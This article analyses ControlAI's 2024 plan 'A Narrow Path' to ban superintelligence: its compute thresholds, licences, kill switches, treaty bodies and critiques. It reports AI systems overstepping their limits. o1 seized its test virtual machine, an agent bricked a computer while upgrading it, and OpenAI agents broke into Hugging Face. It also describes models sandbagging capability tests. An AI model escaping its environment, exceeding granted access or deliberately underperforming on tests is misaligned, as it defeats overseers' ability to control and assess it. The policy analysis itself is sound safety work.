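# ControlAI's "A Narrow Path": the 2024 plan to ban superintelligence and its reception

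## Where the plan came from and what it argues

"A Narrow Path" is a policy plan of about 80 pages to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote it for ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that Miotti founded and directs. The group published it in October 2024. The authors assume that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave a stable world where states coordinate and no single power imposes the solution on the rest. They wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to address the whole problem, and that nobody yet had a full solution.

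Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that substantially surpasses humans across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The term also excludes programs that are superhuman at only one task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far better than any biologist.

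Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a huge body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Intelligence has no agreed unit, so compute serves as a proxy. Lawmakers can set a limit in FLOP, such as 10^24, because operations are countable and large numbers of them require expensive chips in large buildings.

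The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and institutions meant to block superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international bodies so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. Phase 2, Flourishing, is the scientific work that would let people build powerful AI and keep control of it.

### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Much of this thinking developed at Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company that had set out to solve the problem by engineering. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in March 2022. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had built some of the largest open-source language models of the time. On its *Our Story* page, Conjecture compares its approach with that of the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they worried about a powerful engine, while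 several of their rivals died testing machines they could not steer.

Policy work soon began alongside the engineering. Leahy signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July, Miotti, then at Conjecture, published on the company's website a set of priorities for the British government's AI taskforce. Leahy and Alfour also wrote a post complaining that too many of the investors, politicians and AI safety people they had spoken to said a halt to AGI would be great, then added a "but".

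By October 2023 ControlAI was operating under its own name. Miotti (2023) listed both ControlAI and Conjecture as affiliations in *Taking control*. *Taking control* also cited a poll of British voters, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 74% said the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Leahy worked with the group that autumn, around the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, to press governments for a pause.

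Conjecture was still doing research, though. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that its 20 staff were "all in" on Cognitive Emulation, a method of building AI out of small, reliable steps modelled on human reasoning, and that they were already working with their first business customers. Leahy did not announce until March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had been advising, as its US director. The work on Cognitive Emulation probably influenced the plan. Leahy described the goal of that work in 2024 as AI systems of which "we know what they can and cannot do", and the plan would legally require something very close to that.

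### MAGIC and the treaty papers

Most of the plan's mechanisms had already appeared in three papers from the autumn of 2023. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one international laboratory be the only institution in the world permitted to train advanced AI models, defined as those above a set amount of training compute. They suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti put at around the size of ChatGPT. Every member state would ban such training elsewhere on its territory. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit at first, since they already track how much compute their customers use. Later, member states would keep a register of advanced AI chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

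Researchers would work in a laboratory with security matching that of a nuclear weapons programme. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to reproduce existing abilities in designs they could prove safe. They would move slowly to more capable models if this worked, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that testing a finished model was too late, because it might become dangerous during training.

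Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. Better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the threshold would have to keep falling and might eventually become unworkable. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing ones. If research produced a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller, more transparent model, and that method leaked, it could make the largest opaque models much stronger. The paper, also published on Conjecture's site, expressly sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce one.

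The other two papers began to fill that gap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drafted the treaty text article by article. States would regulate any system above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^24, for military as well as civilian use. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they take. The parties would review the thresholds every year in Geneva, and a new agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. (*Taking control* and the treaty now carry Miotti's name alone, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits both to Miotti and Akash Wasil.)

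In *Taking control*, Miotti combined the laboratory and the cap with a rule placing the burden of proof on AI companies, which would have to produce evidence of safety before they built anything above a certain size, as the builders of nuclear reactors do. The voluntary policies that companies were then adopting let development continue until tests showed a model to be dangerous. Governments would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting a training run or withdrawing a model, and would rehearse using it, perhaps by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Under his timetable, one major country would impose a national cap, and most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within 12 months of the British summit.

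That year passed without a treaty, and the 2024 plan reads like a revision that takes this into account. It keeps the joint laboratory, now named GUARD, along with compute thresholds, chip controls and an inspection agency modeled on the nuclear one. It also keeps the idea of passing national bans before an international one, which Hausenloy and colleagues had sketched briefly near the end of their paper.

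The changes are mostly in priorities. In the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory is central and the moratorium protects its monopoly. In "A Narrow Path", the prohibition comes first, and the laboratory arrives in the second phase as one of the means of maintaining it. Legislation, which the earlier authors had set aside, makes up most of Phase 0. Compute is no longer nearly the only test, because the plan adds four safety conditions on what AI systems may do or be used for. The target is also narrower, since the draft treaty would have banned human-level AI outright, whereas the plan aims at superintelligence. Miotti expected most labour to be automated during the 20 years even without superintelligence.

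### The argument

Miotti explained the plan's reasoning step by step in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. The argument starts with a handful of companies that are investing tens of billions of dollars with the explicit goal of building superintelligence. The plan estimates that they could succeed in three to 15 years. The lower figure follows a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The upper one allows for the possibility that adding compute stops producing gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. Miotti's argument depends little on the exact figure, since even ten years is a tight deadline for governments.

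The plan's next premise is that no one can control such a system. Docker objected that ChatGPT seems helpful and reasonably well aligned with its users, and asked why the methods that made it so would not keep working. The main method in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. Miotti compared this to using candy and a stick to train an animal one does not understand, which changes what the animal does in front of the trainer but reveals little about what it has learned or how it will behave elsewhere. Miotti worried less about chatbots than about agents, systems that act in the world by themselves, and said that even the companies did not expect feedback training to scale to superintelligence.

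The premise is also political. If one company discovered how to control a superintelligence, nothing would oblige its competitors to use the method, especially those in other countries. "A Narrow Path" therefore argues that a technical breakthrough would not be enough, which is why it spends so many pages on institutions even though it addresses an engineering problem.

The third premise is that developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do before they train it. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results, show that performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute and data, but they have no underlying theory. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that they indicate ten times the compute will give a more powerful system, but not at what point it will write code at a given human level or become good at persuading people. He compared this to temperature, which people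 could feel long before they had thermometers. Compute is the best available substitute for a direct measure of capability, but it is imperfect. Developers have made large gains at constant compute by changing the balance between a model's size and its data, and OpenAI's o1, new at the time, got better answers by using more compute after training, which a count of training compute does not include.

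So, the authors conclude, nobody should build superintelligence until people can both control it and predict its abilities in advance.

Nobody can identify beforehand the training run that would produce a superintelligence. If a developer could, lawmakers could forbid that run and leave the rest of the industry alone. Instead, the prohibition has to begin earlier, with systems and methods that might lead there, and most of the plan's burden comes from that. But if nobody can predict what a system will do, it is also hard to be certain that it will kill everyone. Miotti did say "I believe we will die" if anybody on the planet can simply go ahead, while granting that some people are sceptical. The plan doesn't need that certainty if one accepts the burden-of-proof rule from 2023, which requires the builder to show that the risk is acceptably low. A reader who puts the chance of extinction near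 zero probably won't be persuaded, because A Narrow Path assumes the risk at the outset.

Docker raised a different worry, that a body able to stop everyone on Earth from developing a technology would have authoritarian power. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people consider that tyranny. He also argued that waiting makes the problem worse, because once dangerous AI has spread widely, only much heavier surveillance could contain it. This reply is fair as long as dangerous AI needs enough hardware to be noticed, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve, a difficulty Hausenloy and colleagues had already conceded.

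The phases are ordered by what each one needs to work. Safety comes first because the authors think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be an irreversible mistake, and because governments can pass laws at home without waiting for a treaty. National laws are fragile, though, because a country that restrains its own companies while others rush ahead will soon be under pressure to stop, and Phase 1 has to remove that pressure. The science comes last because it is slow and researchers in a race have a strong incentive to cut it short. Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" that made the authors ask whether the whole set of measures would really hold that long, and added that new institutions take a long time to build. The figure is not an estimate of how long the science will take. Phase 0 is supposed to stop anyone from building superintelligence for those 20 years, but a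 national law binds only the country that passes it. Unless every state with enough chips legislates at about the same time, Phase 0 depends on Phase 1 almost from the beginning.

### A reader's check of the introduction

When the authors posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one reader checked the four factual claims in the plan's introduction and judged that reasoning or a reliable source supported two of them.

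The first claim that failed was that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity. Its footnote cited a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't establish it. The other claim that failed relied on "reasonable" estimates without saying whose they were. The reader could only guess at their basis, and mentioned a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra in which companies might be willing to spend about $100 billion to create AGI, which might not buy enough compute today.

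The reader accepted the claim that leaders and experts acknowledge the extinction risk, based on two open letters and statements by Altman, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen. The reader thought one citation was overstretched, though, because a report by the consultancy Gladstone recognises the danger but doesn't show that the US government does. The only other claim the reader accepted was that companies say superintelligence is a matter of "when" and not "if". A reply in the thread undermined it by pointing out that one of its two sources was an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, and that both sources hedge, with phrases such as "could arrive". That left only one of the four claims undisputed.

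How much this damages the plan depends on which claims are affected. The four weakly cited claims concern how close superintelligence is and how openly companies pursue it, and better evidence for the pursuit was easy to find even in 2024. They do not include the premises about control and prediction, on which the argument depends. The reader also noticed that many other claims in the introduction had no support, but was willing to forgive this if the later chapters supplied it. The reader's harsher criticism was that the text seemed written to persuade more than to describe, although the reader thought this normal for advocacy and found the plan about as good as other policy writing on AI. Someone replied that a missing footnote does not show that an author has stopped trying to tell the truth. The reader had meant to check the three phases in the same way later, and invited anyone else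 to do it first.

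## How the ban would work inside each country

Under Phase 0, every government would put four safety conditions into law and create a regulator strong enough to enforce them. No AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, be unbounded, or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The last condition is the ban on superintelligence itself. The other three are there because the ban would be ineffective if a system below that level could build one above it, escape the environment where people monitor it, or turn out to have abilities that nobody expected.

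### AIs that improve AIs

The first condition is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves or one another too fast for people to follow. Banning all software that improves software would outlaw a great deal of ordinary programming, so "A Narrow Path" coins the term "found systems" and limits this ban to found systems that improve other found systems. A neural network is a found system because developers find it through mathematical optimization instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading the resulting numbers.

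In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write some code and then uses that code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti answered with clearer cases instead of a yes or no. GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5 would be a breach. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI researchers would be fine, and so would Nvidia's use of AI in chip design, even though faster chips also speed up AI development. Miotti added that the practice gets more dangerous the more a company delegates to a machine it doesn't understand. He said companies should have protocols against it and courts would settle edge cases like the researcher's.

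That edge case covers much of the everyday work at AI companies. In *AI #84* (2024), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that AI already made software engineers much more productive. He asked at what point copying and pasting code written by a model would fall under the ban, and whether anyone could stop it.

One commenter under the LessWrong summary of *A Narrow Path* wanted to drop the condition, arguing that it stops few dangers the other conditions miss and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The authors answered that the definition of found systems restricts the ban to a very small subset of AI activities. The reply was that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI today are found systems, so the measure was still fairly onerous. The reply is right about the definition, but the ban applies only when one found system improves another,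 so someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter doesn't break it. The burden falls almost entirely on AI developers, and it is heavy for them because the definition exempts only tools that few of them would now choose to work with.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government that Kasten signed, has a looser version of the rule, which bars AIs from working on other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The authors had defended this distinction on LessWrong as a boundary, but the word "particularly" makes it only a matter of emphasis.

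A regulator would also need a way to detect breaches. Records could show how much of a company's code a model wrote, but not how much that code contributed to the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes a more workable approach, setting two thresholds for automated research and giving measurable indicators for them. IFP, an American think tank, likewise proposes that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and act only once a company crosses a threshold. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a different framework in June, found no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement.

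AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, so Miotti's 2024 example of a clear breach is close to the normal way of building a model. How much this matters for safety is less certain. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but it is less clear how much that will accelerate AI capabilities. In 2024 a government could still have told companies not to automate much further, but now it would have to make them give up a tool they depend on, before anyone could show that an intelligence explosion was under way.

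### Breaking out

The second condition forbids AIs that can break out of the virtual or physical environment their developers put them in. Miotti compared such a system to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the cell useless. While drafting the policy, he expected cases fairly soon, but not as soon as September 2024, when OpenAI published its report on the model o1. Testers had given o1 a hacking exercise that was broken and could not be solved as set. The model gained control of the virtual machine around the exercise, started a new environment and solved the exercise there. Whether this counts as breaking out is contentious, because o1 crossed one boundary but never left the server. Miotti therefore wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. A company that found the ability to break out in a model would have to remove or constrain that ability, and if the company could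 not, the model "shouldn't be around".

Docker wondered whether this needed a law, since no company wants its models to escape. Miotti replied that a model with access to everything is more useful in the short term, and that companies gain a competitive advantage by granting that access.

Mowshowitz objected that a model's ability to break out depends on its environment. He argued that the models of 2024 were already close to breaking out of sufficiently unprotected environments, and that many people would set them free on purpose. The same newsletter gave an example of an agent that did damage using only the access it had been given. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked the agent to connect to a computer on the local network and then forgot about it. The agent connected, decided to upgrade the operating system, and left the computer unable to start. The 2025 wording covers such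 cases by forbidding access to external systems "even with authorisation" where the regulator deems the degree or scope of access unsafe by design, but this also gives the regulator discretion over nearly every useful agent.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). An inspector could easily have identified this as a breach, but the condition also requires the company to show in advance that its environment will contain the model. It's doubtful that anyone can show this yet for a model that is good at breaking into computers, and developers find out how good a model is at breaking in largely by letting it try.

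### Abilities nobody can rule out

An AI is unbounded if no one can justify in advance any limits on what it will do. Engineers can say how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, and Miotti wanted AI developers to set out their systems' limits in advance too, at least for "capabilities of concern" such as helping to make biological weapons. Each country would draw up a list of these capabilities. Developers would have to submit a safety justification before deployment, but could choose how to make it.

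It is fairly easy to establish what a narrow system can't do. A network that has seen only cancer scans and has no means of running code will not hack anything, and AlphaFold outputs only protein structures. Docker suggested that "unbounded" then simply meant "general". Miotti disagreed, because a developer might bound a general model by guaranteeing that its training data contained no chemistry and that it hadn't worked the subject out from the rest, or might one day inspect its internals well enough to prove what it can't do.

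No developer could do much of this for a general model in 2024, and Miotti's case for the condition depends on that. He said people were still discovering new abilities in models a year after testing. A strict regulator would therefore have had to refuse models already on the market, including ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's assurance that it opposes only superintelligence. A lenient regulator could accept weaker evidence. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a ControlAI brief that restates the scheme for any country, allows for this by describing a safety case as a robust argument for why the AI "won't use" the capabilities of concern. A model with good enough safeguards might meet that standard while still having the dangerous knowledge, whereas Miotti's bridge-builder would want to know that the model lacked it.

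Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could be confident of an AI's bounds once it has tools and acts in the world. Regulators would also have little evidence to rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though developers have tested models for that ability for years.

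### The cap and the licences

The fourth condition needs a measure of general intelligence, which does not exist. Mowshowitz also pointed out that somebody would have to define the limit, measure it and enforce it. The plan relies on licences tied to compute, with a comparison to human workers as a backstop.

ControlAI set out three licences in its 2025 submission. A developer needs a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and must file detailed plans for managing its risks, including procedures for shutting it down. A data centre or cloud provider needs a compute licence if its machines can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. The provider must track its hardware and, much as banks do, check who its customers are. The third licence covers applications built on a licensed model. The developer declares the purpose and sector, and approval is automatic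 if the application is substantially similar to an existing one and adds no significant capability. This licence is meant to prevent a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one harmless use and then selling it for everything else.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The training licence starts at roughly half that amount. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places 10^25 FLOP "at the frontier", where models may already have dangerous capabilities, and says that a threshold of 10^24 would be more cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. In his 2023 draft treaty, Miotti proposed prohibiting everything above 10^24.

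The licensing limit for data centres makes the other compute threshold, 10^25 operations, slow to reach. A data centre just under the limit, running at full speed, would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Miotti described a cap on the size of data centres in the same terms, borrowing the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear inspections. Anyone trying to cheat would have to smuggle in more chips or wait for years, and either would give inspectors time to notice.

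Docker asked about a developer who spreads one training run over a hundred data centres. If each centre were just under the size limit, the run would take less than 12 days. Miotti said slow connections between sites make this inefficient and sanctions should deter it. The inefficiency may not last, because Epoch AI expects that with enough bandwidth, a network of American data centres could support a run of at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2030. The customer checks would have to detect runs split up in this way, since the size limit would not prevent them.

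A limit of 10^25 FLOP on training runs also does not cover much of the work that goes into a model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research showing that companies use most of their research compute to produce data and run internal experiments, rather than for final training runs. The compute licence covers this work, at least in large data centres.

### When algorithms improve

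The more serious problem with any fixed limit on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. One LessWrong commenter, who had written a rival plan, called this the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*, since monitoring large data centres does little to stop developers from improving their algorithms.

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years it has fallen by a factor of 3^5, or 243, so a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train takes about 4 × 10^22, which requires no training licence. The unlicensed data centre that would have needed three years to train it can now do so in under five days, which leaves almost no breakout time.

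The threefold rate is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the closest current estimate, but it covers the price of running models, which can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins. The compute needed for training probably falls more slowly. If it fell 13-fold a year, the threshold would weaken as much in a little over two years as it would in five at the threefold rate.

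A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. In 2023 Miotti gave this job to the proposed international laboratory, and in the later scheme a national AI Safety Board does it. At the threefold rate, the board would have to cut the threshold to 4 × 10^22 within five years to offset algorithmic progress, and each cut would extend the rules to smaller companies and universities whose models nobody worries about today. A government could also try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting what researchers publish, but in the United States that would probably count as a prior restraint on speech, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The first safety condition would slow progress somewhat, if a regulator could enforce it, because it leaves the research to people.

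The plan's other reply is to test what AIs can do. A regulator would give AIs the same tasks as people who work remotely, and a model that outperformed the people would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it had used. Miotti thought governments should start formalising such tests at once, even if the first attempts were poor. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* introduced one such test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A regulator would have to decide what score counts as outperforming people, and at this pace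 that decision could matter quite soon.

The remote-worker test has two weaknesses as a backstop. A model might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised this among other problems in a short critique for a hackathon in June 2025, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The test can also be run only after a model is trained, which Hausenloy and colleagues had considered too late. The great attraction of a compute threshold was that it applies before training, and the remote-worker test lacks that advantage in the cases where the threshold has failed.

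Docker also asked what happens if developers get their gains from compute used after training, as OpenAI did with o1. Miotti said this challenges the compute regime but doesn't invalidate it, and that the first three conditions exist partly because regulating compute was never going to be enough. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend more on the conditions that are hardest to define.

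### Who pulls the switch

Under the plan, the AI developer or the cloud provider shuts a model down in an emergency. A LessWrong reader thought these companies might hesitate because a shutdown would be costly and painful for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The reader then noticed that the plan might already be moving toward regulator control through hardware-enabled mechanisms, with shutdown by the companies as a stopgap.

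These mechanisms are built into the chip. Miotti described chips that could check whether a training run is authorised and whether the developer's licence is still valid, and could report how much compute the run has used. In some designs, a chip can do only a set amount of work before it needs new permission, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding permission. Researchers were still working on prototypes of these mechanisms in 2024, and older chips without them would stay in use for years.

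Until then, under both of ControlAI's later documents, the AI Safety Board can only order a shutdown, which the company must carry out. The risk of delay therefore remains throughout the interim period. Giving the Board direct control would remove that delay, but mistaken or malicious use of the switch could then take down services that millions of people rely on, and any lawsuit for damages would come only after the disruption.

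A Narrow Path would use heavy penalties to make companies obey. The regulator could revoke licences permanently, order a company to delete its systems and have individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases, it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. An agency with these powers must be able to resist pressure from politicians and companies. For the United States, ControlAI proposed a commission whose members would serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from the companies it regulates would fund it. Such independence would be much harder to arrange in China. Even in the United States, the fees could make the agency reluctant to close down a large part of the industry that funds it.

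### Why 20 years

Besides serving as Miotti's "forcing function", the 20-year figure allowed for slow governments and for people's tendency to underestimate how long large projects take, with some margin added. Miotti thought the institutions and the science could be ready sooner if everyone hurried, but said that people who know how long institutions take to build tend to think 20 years is too short.

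The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that also wants a halt, objects to any fixed term. It holds that a halt should last until humanity is ready to build superintelligence safely, and that no one can predict when that will be. If a law expired after 20 years with the science unfinished, the companies could resume their work with far better chips and algorithms.

The disagreement with MIRI over the ban's length is smaller than it looks, because "A Narrow Path" calls for "at least 20 years" and argues that nobody should build superintelligence before people can control it. By that argument, a government that still lacked the science in year 20 would have to renew the ban. But people tend to treat a number in a law as a deadline, and MIRI's rule avoids this by setting no end date. Voters and companies may be less willing to accept such a halt, though, and somebody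 would still have to decide when humanity was ready.

Either version has to keep working as algorithms improve. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in 20 years, so an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 3 × 10^15. A data centre at the licensing limit does that much in a thirtieth of a second. The trend will surely slow long before then, but it would have to slow a great deal for compute limits to hold for the full term. Giftson proposed a set of repairs to the plan but concluded that even those would not guarantee the 20 years.

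## The international bodies and what follows the ban

Phase 1 makes the national bans treaty obligations, so that no government has to hold its own companies back while a rival keeps building. It adds a commission to check that states comply, a joint laboratory called GUARD to build advanced AI for all of them, and a tribunal to rule on disputes.

The treaty would also have to limit how far powerful models spread. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti argued that each new actor with access to a dangerous system adds another chance for something to go wrong and makes it harder for everyone else to justify holding back. Above some level of danger, developers could not publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a regulator would need to know how dangerous a model is before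 its release. This depends on the Phase 0 rule that developers must justify their systems' limits in advance, which is very hard to do for a general model.

### The treaty and its commission

The plan is modeled on arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the 2023 draft, took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons, while the rest promise not to acquire any and get help with civilian nuclear technology. The chemical treaty bans the weapons for every member. Phase 1 resembles the chemical treaty in that no member may build superintelligence, and the nuclear treaty in that members share the peaceful products of a joint laboratory.

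The International AI Safety Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and member states would also monitor one another. Miotti thinks the comparison works because compute, like uranium, is physical. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start with in-person visits, and chips that report their own use might eventually give states a better view of each other's AI than they have of each other's nuclear programmes. He granted that AI differs from nuclear weapons in one big way, because an AI agent can act on its own and anticipate what its overseers will do.

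Docker asked how the United States and China would ever agree to this, given how weakly international law binds powerful states. Miotti cited as precedents the IAEA, which he said works "pretty well", the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. These support his case less than they appear to. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for about two decades, and the convention had no inspectors. The US Congress has never passed a law against cloning people. Miotti thinks cloning would have been valuable to states, but its potential economic and military gains were never close to those of advanced AI. The IAEA does have inspectors, but the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, decide which of their own sites to open to it.

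Miotti's better argument is that if states do not prevent superintelligence together, one of them will have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. He does not believe one country can pull ahead and take over the rest without a fight. This is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not assure a suspicious government that the other side will keep its word.

*A Narrow Path* proposes that the new system take decisions through an Executive Board similar to the UN Security Council. Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats, each with a veto, and a Council would elect further members by a two-thirds majority. These details are quoted from the plan in one of the questions left over from a webinar with Miotti, which Wood (2024) published.

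The questioner thought the vetoes would make wide compliance impossible, and blamed the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. But the plan would have abolished the veto over punishments for violators, and this was one reason the Soviet Union rejected it, so the history gives at least as much reason to worry that removing vetoes would prevent agreement. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust and had spoken at the webinar, replied that states could agree much sooner on a treaty that keeps vetoes. He suggested a quick treaty sufficient for Phase 0 and a stronger one, closer to Baruch's, for the long term. He also saw no reason for work on Phase 1 to wait until Phase 0 is complete.

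### A suspected training run

The commission might begin to suspect a member state of secretly training a forbidden model because of physical signs, such as a site that uses more electricity than its declared chips need, or because of a report from another member that noticed first. The commission then sends inspectors.

Their most useful finding would be the size of the data centre. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take over three years at the licensing limit. If the state has brought in enough undeclared chips to go ten times faster, the run would take less than four months. In that time the commission has to establish what is happening, the tribunal has to rule, and other states have to act on the ruling.

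The state could also refuse entry by claiming that the building does military work. In the interview, Miotti went straight from monitoring to sanctions without saying what inspectors could do if they were refused entry or how much evidence would justify a penalty. He also did not mention the tribunal, which leaves open who would sit on it and whether it could rule against a state that refused to appear.

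He was just as brief about sanctions, saying only that members should impose them on a state that tries to get around the rules. The obvious sanction is to cut off the state's supply of chips, but this works slowly if it already has the chips it needs. Sanctions can also fail against a determined government, such as North Korea's. In 2003, the IAEA reported North Korea's violations to the Security Council, and North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions since then have not made it give up its weapons.

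An accused state with a permanent seat could veto any Executive Board decision against it. The tribunal might still find the state guilty, but someone would have to enforce the finding. The draft agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has a similar weakness, because inspections require unanimous approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

### What GUARD may build

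The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory of the member states, similar to CERN, the European particle physics centre, but with the security of a national defence project. It would be allowed to do more advanced research than private companies, and members would receive whatever it had proven safe. The commission would keep anyone from competing with GUARD. GUARD would help the commission in return by giving ambitious states an alternative to secret projects of their own.

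The plan's own premises make GUARD risky, though. Developers cannot tell before training what a model will be able to do, and GUARD would train the most capable models that anyone is allowed to build. Strict security protects a laboratory against thieves and spies, but it is less help against a model that is much more capable than expected. Miotti was clear that GUARD is for AI that people can control and must not build superintelligence. But until somebody can identify the point at which AI becomes superintelligent, the laboratory won't know how far below it to stay.

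Docker asked why a country like Nigeria should join when its economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that superintelligence would endanger Nigeria too, and that members would get GUARD's products, which could help with scientific problems and automate some kinds of work. Docker pointed out that many of these advances could also do harm, and wondered whether Nigeria would ever receive them. Miotti conceded much of this, saying that a more powerful AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, would have no aims of its own but could still help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to member governments, and would hold others back until it could prove them safe. Nigeria may therefore have to wait longer for the more powerful products, while the drawbacks of joining begin at once.

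A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *A Narrow Path* thought the AI industry might be more willing to accept GUARD if the laboratory could raise money by selling stock and model subscriptions, as companies do. The commenter expected this to also make the laboratory more productive, which would shorten the dangerous period of an arms race.

Selling access could work. GUARD could keep the weights on its own machines, charge for models it had already proven safe and cut off customers who abused them. Selling shares is harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Shareholders would want new products every year, which is the pressure the ban is supposed to remove, and they would have a claim on profits that are due to member states under the treaty. But companies that had lost business to the ban might accept shares as compensation, and the plan would benefit from more support in the industry.

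### The science that would end the wait

The ban and the treaty are supposed to give researchers time for Phase 2, in which they would learn to build what Miotti calls transformative AI. He uses the term for AI that can automate a large amount of work and research but remains a tool under human control, and he explicitly excludes superintelligence.

Researchers would first develop a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it. If they knew how much intelligence a system needs to overpower people, regulators could set a limit below that level, with a safety margin like those engineers use, and permit everything under the limit. Miotti thought existing benchmarks were of little use for this. AI researchers keep writing harder exams, and models soon master them, sometimes because they have trained on the questions. These exams mostly compare AIs with one another, whereas a government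 needs to know how AI compares with people, for instance whether a model could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. He would start with crude comparisons and refine them.

The Remote Labor Index now provides a comparison of this kind, but only for finished models. A regulator in Phase 2 would want to know the score before training begins. To predict it, researchers need a theory of how a model's abilities depend on the compute, data and methods used to develop it.

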